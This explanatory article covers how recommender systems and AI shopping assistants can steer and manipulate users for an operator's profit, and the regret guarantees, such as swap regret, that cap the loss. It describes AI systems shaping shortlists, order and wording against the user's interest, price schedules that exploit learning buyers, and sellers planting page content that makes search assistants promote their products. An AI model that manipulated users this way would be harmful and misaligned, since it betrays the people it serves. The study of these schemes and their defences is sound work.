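# Manipulation of users by recommender and assistant systems, and the guarantees that limit it

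## How a system can steer a user, and what regret measures

Recommender systems select a few items from a large stock to show a person, such as videos in a feed, products in a shop, or links on a results page. Chat assistants now do the same in conversation. The system's operator usually earns something from the person's choice, perhaps a commission or an advertising fee, and the most profitable choice may not be the best one for the person. Philosophers and AI researchers ask when influence over a choice becomes manipulation. Game theorists and computer scientists study how much a person who chooses repeatedly can lose to a system that sets the terms, and they have proved guarantees that cap the loss.

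In an ordinary case from late 2026, a shopper looking for a gift tells an assistant their budget and the recipient's age and tastes, and it returns a shortlist with reviews and price comparisons, as The Business Times described in *Who picked this gift?* (2026). The shopper considers a handful of products and never sees the thousands that the assistant left out.

### What a system controls

A system can steer a user first through its choice of which items to shortlist. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) calls the few brands a language model returns the "generated set", and points out that its members and their order can both change when someone repeats the same request. Order has a separate effect, because shoppers' attention concentrates near the top of a list. Wording also affects choices. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an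 operation more often when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, though the two figures are equivalent. In a chat, as *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) notes, one model both picks the products and writes the descriptions.

The system can also steer a shopper through prices, which it may set itself or may influence through the sellers who compete for a place on the list. An assistant can also be designed to ask the shopper particular questions. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) cites a model in which a platform that wants quick sales gains by asking little about the shopper's preferences, while a platform that earns commission can gain by asking more, because the extra questions raise sellers' prices.

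Steering here means changing what a user chooses through any of these levers. A system can steer a user without making a false statement or ranking products badly. Guo and colleagues show this with a model of three products of different quality, in which shoppers give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out in a comparison. As an invented example, suppose three coffee machines are worth $200, $160 and $80 to a shopper who gives differences in quality only half their true weight. A shop stocks the best and the worst, at $105 and $50. The best machine is worth $120 more, which feels like $60, and costs $55 more, so the shopper buys it and comes out $95 ahead. Now the shop adds an assistant that can also find the middle machine, sold elsewhere for $70, and the price of the best machine drops to $100. The assistant correctly lists the best and middle machines as the top two. The best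 machine is worth $40 more than the middle one, but this feels like $20 and the price gap is $30, so the shopper buys the middle machine and comes out $90 ahead. That is $5 worse than with no assistant, even though the best machine was on the list and cost less than before.

### When steering is manipulation

Whether a case like this is manipulation depends on the definition, and there is no agreed one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals roughly into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has known counterexamples. For instance, people commonly consider nagging and guilt trips manipulative, though neither hides anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people toward a goal without their full awareness or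 understanding, and adds that researchers disagree on how to tell it from legitimate influence.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) divides the dispute over manipulation into four aspects: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The division is useful mainly because each aspect is hard for a different reason.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. To look for this incentive, one can draw a causal diagram and check whether a path runs from the system's actions to its reward through the person's beliefs or habits. Such a path doesn't show that the system will influence people, because training may have been too short, or the data too limited, for it to act on the incentive.

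Requiring intent in a definition of manipulation would separate a steady pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues count a behaviour as intended if one can understand the system as planning how the behaviour affects some objective. Testing for that usually takes access to the system's own model of the world, which can rarely be inspected in language models. Without the requirement, though, a recommender that tries a harmful item once while exploring at random would count as a manipulator.

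The four researchers lean towards treating covertness as necessary for manipulation, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they reject it. But it is unclear what the person has to be unaware of. Hardly anyone knows how a feed ranks posts, and if that is enough, most recommenders are always covert. The encyclopedia's examples of nagging also count against the requirement, because nagging is overt but can seem manipulative.

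Measuring harm requires a baseline. Comparing people with how they were before they used a system fails because people change anyway, often for the better. Comparing them with how they would have been without the system requires choosing an alternative, such as a chronological feed, a competitor's feed, or no feed. Some influence that people don't notice also does good. For example, when a country makes organ donation the default on its forms, registrations rise sharply because people rarely bother to change a default.

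From here on, manipulation means steering that serves the system's aim against the user's interest, usually without the user's knowledge. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a similar account, centred on non-transparent influence whose results favour the AI, its designers or a third party. The definition used here depends on incentive and harm, and requires neither covertness nor intent. It is useful because anyone who can write down what each choice is worth to the system and to the user can apply it. The coffee shopper was steered but not manipulated, because the shop earns no commission on the machine sold elsewhere. The organ donation default is not manipulation either, as long as it serves the people who accept it.

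The definition adopted here does not count a trick as manipulation if it happens to leave its target better off. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) do count it in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They distinguish harm in the process, which is damage to a person's ability to reason, from harm in the outcome. They also give evidence that the two should be measured separately. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

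### Repeated choice and external regret

One bad purchase shows little, but the theory of regret can summarize a long series of purchases in a single number. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) sets out the standard model. In each of n rounds, the system assigns each of k options a payoff between 0 and h, which is what the option is worth to the user, in money or otherwise. The user picks an option without yet knowing the payoffs. The user then receives the payoff of the chosen option and sees the payoffs of the other options, and the system sees the choice. The system may set payoffs with any motive and may use everything that happened in earlier rounds.

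External regret is how much more the user would have gained from the best single option in every round, with the system's offers held as they were. Write uᵢ(a) for the payoff of option a in round i and aᵢ for the option the user chose. Per round, the regret is

(1/n) × [ maxₐ Σᵢ uᵢ(a) − Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ) ]

Suppose a shopper orders groceries every week and can take the assistant's first suggestion, take its second suggestion, or repeat an old basket. Payoffs are dollars saved, between 0 and 10.

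| Week | First suggestion | Second suggestion | Old basket | Shopper's choice | Shopper's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | First | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | First | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 | Second | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | Second | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | Old basket | 4 |
| Total | 17 | 23 | 20 | | 21 |

The best single option was the second suggestion, which would have made 23. The shopper made 21, so the external regret is 2 in total, or 0.40 per week.

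A way of choosing is no-regret if this average goes to zero as rounds accumulate, whatever the system does. Always picking the option with the best record so far is not no-regret, because a system that knows the record can predict the next choice and assign a payoff of 0 to that option and 1 to every other. The user then gets nothing, while at least one fixed option would have given a payoff of 1 in at least half the rounds. Hartline shows that the same attack works against every rule that doesn't use randomness.

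### Exponential weights

The best-known method that works is exponential weights. Every option starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the user multiplies each option's weight by (1 + ε)^(payoff/h), where ε is a learning rate chosen in advance. The user then picks an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Good options gain probability quickly, but no option's probability ever reaches 1, so the system cannot predict the next pick with certainty.

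With ε set to 1 for easy arithmetic, an option's weight doubles when it pays the full $10. In the grocery example, the three options each start with a probability of one third. After week 1 the probabilities are about 37%, 30% and 32%, and going into week 5 they are 30%, 36% and 34%. The expected total over the five weeks is 19.8, a regret of 0.64 per week. The shopper in the table did slightly better by luck.

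The case for the method is what happens later. With ε set to √(ln k / n), the expected regret per round is at most

2h√(ln k / n)

For five weeks and three options, the bound is $9.37 out of a possible $10, which is almost no protection. For ten options and 1,000 rounds, it is 96 cents. Going from ten options to a hundred raises that only to $1.36, because the bound depends on the number of options only through its logarithm. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds, and someone who shops once a week needs 19 years to reach 1,000.

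Real shoppers are even worse off, because they rarely learn what the products they passed over were like. A variant of the method deals with this by trying each option occasionally and dividing each observed payoff by the probability of picking that option, which makes the estimates right on average. The best bound Hartline gives for this case is 2.63h√(k ln k / n). With the same ten options and 1,000 rounds, the bound rises from 96 cents to $3.99.

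### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is strong in one respect, because it holds whether or not the system acts in good faith. But it compares the user's result only with the best single option the system offered. Since the system chooses the options, it can offer only poor ones, and the user can then have zero regret and still get a poor result.

It also leaves out the gains from switching at the right moments. A shopper who took the best option each week in the table would have saved $29, while the benchmark is $23. No method can guarantee the $29, because a system could choose each week's good option by tossing a coin. Stricter measures lie between the two, such as swap regret, which measures what the user would have gained by replacing one option with another every time they chose the first.

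Comparing choices "with the system's offers held as they were" assumes that the system would have made the same offers whatever the user chose. If the shopper had taken the second suggestion every week, the assistant might have noticed and made that suggestion worse. Policy regret accounts for such reactions. The model also assumes that today's choice does not change what tomorrow's options are worth to the user. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, give a small example in which it does. A viewer's attention span halves at each step and grows by the quality of the last video, and watch time is quality times attention span. If the feed permanently halves its quality, watch time eventually falls to a quarter of what it was. A calculation for a single round, with attention span held fixed, would show it falling only by half.

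Finally, the user has to judge payoffs correctly after the fact. If the coffee shopper bought a machine every week and learned what each was really worth, regret against the best machine would be $10 a round, and a no-regret method would shift the shopper's choices back to that machine. But most people buy a coffee machine only every few years, so they get little of this feedback.

### The user as a person or a program

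These numbers change when software makes the choices, because a program can make thousands of decisions a day and follow a rule like exponential weights exactly. Marketplace, in *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), reported on assistants such as Meta's Muse that hunt for deals and complete the purchase. It quoted the marketing professor Koen Pauwels, who finds bots "more consistent and rational than we humans are". Retailers make higher margins on advertising than on goods, and bots do not buy on impulse. Amazon cut Muse off from its site in September 2026, citing privacy and security. Automated shoppers are still uncommon, and about 7% of Americans in a PwC survey said they would let AI complete a transaction.

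Here, "user" means the person, or software acting for the person, who chooses among what the system offers. Software has its own weaknesses. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) draws on findings that language models are sensitive to the order of options, and that sellers can write page content that makes search assistants promote their products and discredit competitors'. Alexa for Shopping also builds carts and makes routine purchases, but it belongs to Amazon, so we can't assume it acts for the user without checking what it optimises.

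### The commitment value

Regret measures how well the user does. To tell whether a system has gained by steering, one also needs its commitment value, which is the most it can earn per round by announcing one fixed strategy, possibly randomized, to a user who then picks the best response. The term comes from *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016). Much of the literature calls the same quantity the Stackelberg value.

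Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains it with a two-by-two game whose payoffs also fit a shop. The shop's assistant shows two items, the best one for the user and a sponsored one, and decides which goes on top. The sponsor pays the shop 1 if the sponsored item is on top, and the shop earns another 2 if the user takes the top item, whichever it is. The user gains 1 from the best item and nothing from the sponsored one. In each cell, the shop's payoff comes first.

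| | User takes the top item | User takes the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored item on top | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Best item on top | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the two sides move at the same time, the system earns 1 more by putting the sponsored item on top, whatever the user does. The user can work this out and takes the second item, so both earn 1. If the system can commit to putting the best item on top, the user takes the top item and the system earns 2. The system can earn even more by committing to a mixture. If it puts the sponsored item on top 49% of the time, the top item is still the user's better choice, and the system earns 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49 on average. As that share approaches 50%, the system's average earnings approach 2.5, which is the commitment value.

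The user's share at that point is about one half, down from 1 when nobody could commit. A system can therefore take a lot from a user who is fully informed and makes no mistakes. If a system gains more than the commitment value, the excess must come from the way the user learns, but a gain at or below that value is not necessarily fair to the user.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) show in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild conditions, a system can earn an average arbitrarily close to the commitment value against any no-regret user. It can do this by repeating its committed strategy, adjusted slightly so that the intended response is strictly the user's best one. The share of rounds in which the user chooses anything else then approaches zero as the rounds continue.

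When the user has just two options, the system can't earn more than the commitment value in the long run. In the shop game, the best item must have been on top in at least half of the rounds in which a user with zero regret chose the top item. Otherwise, the user would have done better by always taking the second item. So the system averages at most 2.5 over those rounds, and it never earns more than 1 in the others. This argument fails with three or more options. Deng and colleagues construct games in which a system that changes its behaviour over time earns more than the commitment value per round, on average, from users whose external regret still goes to zero. Hartline calls a way of choosing "manipulable" if it allows this.

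## A seller that takes the whole gain from a shopper who learns

Hartline traces the idea of manipulable learning to a pricing problem. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studied a seller who offers one item to the same buyer in each of T rounds, as a search engine does when it keeps auctioning an advertising slot that only one company wants. The seller represents the system, and the buyer represents the user.

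At the start of each round, the buyer learns what the item is worth to them, which varies randomly between 0 and 1. For each possible bid, the seller has chosen a chance of getting the item and a price no higher than the bid. The buyer bids without knowing that chance or price. A higher bid never lowers either one. A bid of 0 costs nothing and gets nothing, so the buyer can always stay out.

The buyer keeps a separate record for each value. Regret compares the buyer's gains with what the buyer would have gained by using the best single bid for each value every time that value came up. The mathematics is the same if many shoppers, each with a fixed value, arrive at random and the seller can't tell them apart.

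In the main example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time, and 1 a quarter of the time. The buyer always buys at a fixed price of 1/4, buys in half the rounds at 1/2, and buys in a quarter of them at 1. Each of these prices earns the seller 1/4 per round on average, and no other fixed price earns more, so the commitment value is 1/4. The item is worth 1/2 per round to the buyer on average, and no seller can take more than that in the long run, because a no-regret buyer does at least about as well as someone who always bids 0. Over 12,000 rounds, the best fixed price therefore earns 3,000, and the total value to the buyer is 6,000.

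### Learners that follow the record

The seller's advantage depends on how the buyer learns. An option's total is the reward it would have given if chosen in every round so far. Over T rounds, a learning method is γ-mean-based if it picks an option with probability at most γ whenever that option's total is more than γT below another's. It is mean-based if γ can shrink to zero as T grows.

Braverman and colleagues prove that several of the most common no-regret methods are mean-based. These include exponential weights, also called Multiplicative Weights, and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, which adds a random bonus to each option's total and picks the highest. They also include EXP3, a version of exponential weights for users who see only the payoff of the option they picked. Running a separate copy of a method for each value keeps it mean-based.

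These methods randomize heavily only when the options' total payoffs so far are close. With two options, payoffs between 0 and 1 per round, and 12,000 rounds, exponential weights picks an option whose total trails by 600 only about 1% of the time. A seller who keeps the totals far apart can therefore predict the buyer's choices almost perfectly.

### Free, then expensive

The seller allows just two bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 1 always gets the item. For the first 6,000 rounds the item is free, and for the last 6,000 it costs 1.

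The table shows the buyer's record at each value, calculated as if the buyer had held that value in every round. The record of bidding 0 stays at zero, so the buyer bids 1 as long as the record of bidding 1 is positive.

| Buyer's value | Record after 6,000 free rounds | Change per round at price 1 | Buyer stops after round | Final record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,500 | −3/4 | 8,000 | 0 |
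| 1/2 | 3,000 | −1/2 | 12,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 0 | 12,000 | 6,000 |

When the item is worth 1/4, the buyer gains a total of 1,500 while it is free, then loses 3/4 per round until that gain is gone by round 8,000. From then on, the buyer bids 0. When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer gains more while it is free and loses less per round afterward, so the gain lasts exactly until the end. When the item is worth 1, the price never exceeds its value, so the buyer has no reason to stop buying.

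Between rounds 6,001 and 8,000 the buyer pays 1 every time, which brings the seller 2,000. In the remaining 4,000 rounds the buyer pays 1 only when the item is worth 1/2 or more, which is half the time, so the seller earns another 2,000. The total is 4,000, or T/3, compared with T/4 from the best fixed price. These figures assume the buyer always chooses the option with the better record. A real mean-based method may choose either option when the records are nearly equal, but the effect on the seller's revenue per round vanishes as T grows.

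The buyer has no regret at any point. At a value of 1/4, they finish with zero. Always bidding 0 would also have given them zero, and always bidding 1 would have lost 3,000. At a value of 1/2, they finish with zero, as they would have by always bidding 0 or always bidding 1. At a value of 1, they bid 1 every time, and no other fixed bid would have done better. The buyer also has no regret after any earlier round, because they change bids only when the two records are equal.

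A buyer who took the free items and then stopped would have kept records of 1,500 and 3,000 at the two lower values. External regret does not count this loss because it leaves out gains from switching.

How much the schedule hurts the buyer overall is less clear, because it depends on what the seller would otherwise have charged. The buyer keeps 1,500 over the 12,000 rounds when each value is weighted by how often it occurs. A fixed price of 1/4 would have left them 3,000, a price of 1/2 the same 1,500, and a price of 1 nothing. So the schedule leaves the buyer worse off only if the seller would otherwise have charged 1/4. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a buyer could sometimes do better by learning in a way a seller can exploit.

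### A schedule that needs no observation

The seller writes the whole schedule before the first round and never changes it. They don't need to see the buyer's bids or know the buyer's value in any round. They only need to know that the buyer uses a mean-based method and roughly how many rounds there will be.

The seller would have made the same offers whatever the buyer did, so the buyer doesn't overpay because the system would have reacted to different choices. Hiding choices from the seller therefore doesn't protect the buyer against this schedule, though it may help against a seller who sets prices after watching the customer.

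### Taking the whole value

With two bids, the seller earns 4,000 of a possible 6,000. The buyer still gets a lot for free when the item is worth 1, and stops buying in the last third when it is worth 1/4. Braverman and colleagues deal with both problems by adding more options and staggering them so that each becomes free as the previous one becomes expensive.

Suppose the first option is free for 1,200 rounds and then costs 1. The second gives nothing for 1,200 rounds, is free for the next 1,080, and then costs 1. The third gives nothing for 2,280 rounds, is free for the next 972, and then costs 1. Later options follow the same pattern, each with a free period 10% shorter than the last.

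If the item is worth 1/2 to a buyer, the first option's record is 600 after 1,200 rounds. It then falls by 1/2 per round while the second option's record rises by 1/2, so the two meet after 600 rounds. The buyer pays 1 in each of those rounds and then moves to the second option, which is still free. When that option starts to charge, it leads the third by 540, and the buyer pays 1 in each of 540 more rounds before moving on. The totals paid on successive options are 600, 540, 486 and so on, and with enough options they add up to nearly 6,000. The buyer has received 12,000 items worth 1/2 each, so they have paid almost exactly what the items were worth.

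The trick works even if the seller does not know the buyer's value, v. Each round, the old option's record falls by 1 − v and the new one's rises by v, so the gap between them always closes by 1. The lead at the start of each expensive period is proportional to v, so the number of overpriced rounds is too. A buyer with a value of 1/4 pays 300, then 270, and about 3,000 in all. A buyer with a value of 1 never leaves the first option and pays 10,800.

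The seller's revenue, weighted by how often each value occurs, is about 5,700 of the possible 6,000. Shortening the first free period to 600 rounds, and making each later one 5% shorter than the last, raises it to about 5,850. With enough rounds, the seller can get as close as they like to T/2 by continuing this way. The same schedule works for any distribution of values.

### Buyers who never overbid

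Both schedules rely on a buyer who is willing to bid 1 for an item worth less than 1. In ordinary advertising auctions, where the winner pays their own bid or the next highest, bidding above one's value never helps. A sensible buyer might therefore rule out such bids and learn only which of the remaining bids work best.

The seller can still beat the best fixed price by lowering the minimum price over time. In the example, a bid of 1/2 always gets the item for 1/2. A bid of 1/4 gets nothing for the first 4,000 rounds, and after that it gets the item for 1/4.

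When the item is worth 1/4, the buyer bids 1/4 and gets it in the last 8,000 rounds. When it is worth 1/2, the buyer bids 1/2 at first and switches to 1/4 as soon as that bid starts to win. (The buyer gains nothing from the early purchases, so in practice the seller would charge slightly less than 1/2 to make sure they happen.) When the item is worth 1, the buyer has already gained 2,000 from bidding 1/2 by the time the lower bid starts to win. The lower bid then gains 3/4 per round instead of 1/2, but its total catches up only in round 12,000, so the buyer pays 1/2 to the end.

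The seller collects 1,000, 1,000 and 1,500 from the three values, for a total of 3,500, or 7T/24. As before, the buyer has no regret. At a value of 1, the buyer would have gained 6,000 by always bidding 1/2 or by always bidding 1/4.

Braverman and colleagues show that a falling minimum price is the best a seller can do against a mean-based buyer who never overbids. Write qᵢ for how often the value vᵢ occurs, xᵢ for the share of rounds in which the buyer gets the item at that value, and uᵢ for the buyer's average gain. The most the seller can earn per round is the solution to

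maximize Σᵢ qᵢ(vᵢxᵢ − uᵢ), subject to uᵢ ≥ (vᵢ − vⱼ)xⱼ for every lower value vⱼ

with each xᵢ between 0 and 1 and no uᵢ below zero. For these three values the answer is exactly 7/24. A buyer who could copy their own behaviour at a lower value would insist on more, namely uᵢ ≥ (vᵢ − vⱼ)xⱼ + uⱼ, since copying would also bring in whatever that behaviour gains at the lower value. With the extra term, a buyer with a value of 1 would have to keep 2/3 per round instead of 1/2, and the seller's revenue would fall back to 1/4.

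Refusing to overbid protects the buyer well in this example, but the amount of protection varies. If values range from 1 to H and are distributed so that every fixed price earns 1, the seller can earn an amount that grows like ln ln H, while the buyer's whole value grows like ln H. The protection also depends on the rule that a higher bid never lowers the chance of getting the item. Without that rule, the seller can again take nearly everything, even from a buyer who never overbids.

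*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the first result to any number of buyers whose values follow the same distribution. This is harder because the seller must also find out in each round who values the item most. The auction alternates between two kinds of period. In the first, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which rewards buyers for revealing what the item is worth to them. In the second, the same auction continues with large surcharges until the buyers' average gain is close to zero. The four researchers call the design fairly impractical. They also found that the result for buyers who never overbid does not extend to several buyers in any simple way, and that falling minimum prices are then not always the seller's best choice.

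### Comparing with lower values

In the free-then-expensive example, the buyer learns to stop at round 8,000 when the item is worth 1/4 but keeps paying to the end when it is worth 1/2. Stopping at round 8,000 in the second case too would have left the buyer with a net gain of 2,000 instead of zero.

Braverman and colleagues use this observation to fix the problem. The buyer runs one copy of an ordinary no-regret method for each value. Each copy can choose a bid, or it can use the current choice of the copy for a lower value, which is what the buyer would do now if the item were worth less. Since each copy has low regret against everything it can choose, the buyer has low regret against acting as if the item were worth less. The method resembles protection against swap regret, except that the buyer swaps values instead of options.

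Against this buyer, a seller can't earn more than the commitment value per round in the long run, even if the seller sees the probabilities of the buyer's next choice before setting prices. The proof turns the whole history into a price list for a single sale. Each entry gives the average chance of getting the item and the average payment for a buyer with a particular value. This buyer would not have done better by acting as if the item were worth less, and so would not prefer an entry meant for a lower value. The list would therefore earn about as much in one sale as the seller earned per round, and no price list for a single sale earns more than the best fixed price.

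Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* that the repair increases the buyer's regret. When the item can have any value between 0 and 1, the buyer's total regret grows like T^(7/8), while the best methods keep it to √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 178,000 against 1,000.

Later algorithms avoid this drawback in auctions. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, 2024) has the buyer learn by gradient ascent, adjusting the bidding rule a little after each round in the direction that would have paid more. The paper proves that this keeps regret at √T and limits the seller to what the best fixed auction would earn.

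Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, showed that any no-regret method, not only gradient ascent, can protect the buyer from exploitation if the buyer learns one bidding rule for all values together, in which a higher value never leads to a lower bid. The buyer represents this rule as a list of how often it makes each bid. After each round, it calculates how much a small increase in each of those shares would have gained, and gives the results to the learning method as payoffs. Even exponential weights works this way, although a seller can exploit it when the buyer runs it separately for each value. The seller can also change the type of auction every round, as long as raising a bid never lowers the chance of winning and bidding 0 costs nothing.

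Using these small changes as payoffs is essential. Cai, Luo and colleagues give an example in which the buyer does better than every fixed bidding rule, and so has negative regret, but the seller still earns more than the commitment value in the long run.

### Whether real buyers behave this way

A buyer looks irrational if, for 2,000 rounds, it pays 1 whenever the item is worth only 1/4 to it. Braverman and colleagues agree that a more thoughtful learner would do better, and their own repair is an example. But they argue that the mistake is obvious only to someone who knows the price schedule. A buyer partway through can't tell whether high prices are the new norm or an anomaly, and most standard learning methods would keep buying.

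This reply is convincing for the first few hundred expensive rounds, but not for thousands. A person would surely stop sooner than a program running exponential weights, which gives old rounds as much weight as recent ones. The falling minimum price is easier to believe, since nobody ever pays more than the item is worth. A buyer with a value of 1 just has to keep making a bid that has always worked, without noticing that a lower one would now work too. Search engines rarely publish how they set minimum prices, so advertisers mostly have to learn from experience.

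*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) provides some evidence on how real bidders learn. The researchers examined a week of bids from nine advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing. They chose accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, and so were probably using software. They couldn't see what a click was worth to each advertiser, so for each advertisement they looked for the value that would make the bidder's regret smallest. For nearly 30% of an account's advertisements, that regret was almost zero. For the rest, it was spread roughly evenly between zero and 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

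Braverman and colleagues cite this study as evidence that behaviour on Bing is largely consistent with no-regret learning. That reading seems generous, because the study's researchers picked the most favourable value in every case, so true regret may be higher than they estimated. They also made no assumption about which method the advertisers used. Low regret is compatible with both mean-based learning and the repaired methods, so we can't tell from the data whether Bing could have exploited these bidders.

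Nisan and Noti (*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, 2016) avoided the problem of unknown values by assigning each participant a random value per click, between 21 and 45 coins. They put 120 people into groups of five to compete for advertising positions in 1,500 simulated auctions, one per second. Regret fell as participants gained experience. Over the second half of the session, it averaged 10% to 20% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, depending on the auction rules and whether participants had been told their value.

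Losses varied widely between participants. Those with the highest value lost less than 6%, while those with the lowest lost more than 50%, though of a smaller possible gain. The low-value participants bid as if clicks were worth more to them than they were, apparently because sensible bids would have left them in the worst positions. Values were assigned at random, so differences in skill or education can't explain the result. The overbidding casts doubt on the assumption that buyers never overbid, which limits the seller to 7T/24 in the example. The participants with the lowest values overbid most, and in the free-then-expensive schedule these are the buyers who pay furthest above their value.

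## A stronger guarantee that removes the gain from changing behaviour

External regret compares totals, so gains in one period can offset losses in another. Swap regret avoids this by measuring regret separately for each option, over the rounds in which the user chose it. A user who keeps swap regret low prevents the system from earning more than its commitment value by changing its behaviour, as long as the user has no private information and is the only one learning.

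### Swap regret

Let f be a rule that names a replacement for each option. It might replace an assistant's first suggestion with the second and leave everything else alone. As before, uᵢ(a) is the payoff of option a in round i, and aᵢ is the option the user chose. Swap regret per round is

(1/n) × max_f Σᵢ [ uᵢ(f(aᵢ)) − uᵢ(aᵢ) ]

Some of these rules replace every option with the same one. External regret is computed from only those rules, so swap regret is at least as large. A method is no-swap-regret if its average swap regret goes to zero whatever the system does. Every such method is therefore also no-regret.

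With two options, the converse also holds. Besides always taking the first option and always taking the second, the only other rule is to swap them. The user's gain from swapping is the sum of the gains from the other two rules, so it is small if both of those are small. Deng and colleagues use this argument to prove the two-option cap that held in the shop game.

### Building a no-swap-regret method

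Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret method into a no-swap-regret one, and Hartline gives a short proof. The user runs k copies of the method, one for each option. Each copy learns what the user should do in place of its option. In every round, each copy produces probabilities for all k options, and the user must merge these k sets into one.

Suppose there are two options. The copy for the first option gives 80% to the first and 20% to the second, and the copy for the second option gives 40% and 60%. The user then chooses the first option with probability 2/3. The user would have the same chance of choosing it by picking the first copy with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, then following the chosen copy, since 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 40% = 2/3. Probabilities with this property exist for any number of options.

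After the round, the user multiplies the payoffs of all options by the probability they gave to each copy's option, and reports the results to that copy. In the example, the first copy records two thirds of each payoff and the second records one third. Each copy therefore learns mainly from rounds in which the user was likely to choose its option.

The proof adds up the guarantees of the copies. Each copy has low regret on the payoffs it records, so following it was nearly as good as any fixed replacement for its option. Under the merging rule, the total payoff from following the copies equals what the user earned on average. The fixed replacements, one for each option, together make up a rule f, so the user did nearly as well as under any such rule. If each copy has regret at most r per round, swap regret is at most kr per round.

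With exponential weights, a refinement of this argument lowers the bound to 2h√(k ln k / n), where h is the largest possible payoff. For ten options, payoffs up to $10 and 1,000 rounds, the bound is $3.03 per round, compared with 96 cents for external regret. It takes 10,000 rounds to fall to 96 cents. In return, the user needs no information about the system's objective.

### A game with three options

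A game from Deng and colleagues illustrates the benefit of the stronger guarantee. They use it to show that a system can get more than the commitment value, and Hartline also works through it. The system chooses Up or Down, and the user chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell lists the system's payoff first. The user's payoff of 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
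| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The system gains only when it plays Down and the user chooses Right. No fixed strategy gives it a positive average payoff. If the system plays Down more than half the time, Mid is the user's best option and the system loses 2. If it plays Down half the time or less, its average payoff from Right is at most 0. The commitment value is therefore 0.

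Suppose the system plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500 rounds against a user who always picks the option with the best total so far. A mean-based learner behaves almost the same way as this user.

| After round | Record of Left | Record of Mid | Record of Right | User's choice since the last row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right |

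The system earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, for a total of 900, or an average of 0.9 per round over all 1,000 rounds. Replacing the 0.1 with a smaller number brings the average as close to 1 as one likes.

The user ends with a total payoff of 0. The best single option would also have given 0, so external regret is zero. But Mid was the best option throughout the second half, and the user avoided it because it had done badly in the first half. The user would have gained 450 by playing Mid whenever they played Right, so swap regret is 0.45 per round.

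A no-swap-regret user escapes this manipulation because the copy for Right has almost no data from the first half, when the user hardly ever chose Right. Once the user moves to Right, nearly all of that copy's data comes from Down rounds, in which Mid gives the user 1 and Right gives 0. The copy soon shifts to Mid, and the user follows. From then on, the system loses 2 per round instead of gaining 2.

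### Why the cap holds

Deng and colleagues prove that in every game of this kind, no system can earn more than its commitment value per round in the long run from a no-swap-regret user, even if the system reacts to the user's past choices. The proof has four steps.

1. Sort the rounds into groups according to the option the user chose.
2. For each group, count how often the system took each of its actions. These frequencies describe a randomized strategy that the system could have announced in advance.
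3. The group's option must be a best response to that strategy, or very nearly one. If another option had done clearly better over those rounds, the user would have gained by swapping, and swap regret would be high. The only exceptions are groups too small to matter.
4. The commitment value is the most the system can earn from any announced strategy when the user responds with a best option. So the system averages no more than that in each group, and no more than that overall.

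External regret is too weak for step 3. In the three-option game, the group for Right consists of 450 Down rounds, and Mid is a much better response to Down. Right would be a best response only if at least half of the group were Up rounds, in which case the system would no longer gain from Right.

A guarantee of no external regret is enough in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss. In these games, a user who does as well as the best single option limits the system to its commitment value. Manipulation of this kind is therefore possible only when the two sides' interests partly overlap, as they usually do between a shop and its customers.

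### Nothing weaker works in every game

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, show that low swap regret is also necessary. For any method the user follows, and any sequence of payoffs on which its total swap regret is R, they build a game in which the system can feed the user exactly this sequence. The system's payoff in this game is always half of what the user would gain by making the best swap, so it collects R/2 over the whole sequence. The system's commitment value is at most zero, because a user who responds with a best option has nothing to gain by swapping.

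The three-option game nearly has this form. The system's payoff from Right is always twice what the user would gain by swapping to Mid, so the user's swap regret of 450 corresponds to earnings of 900 for the system.

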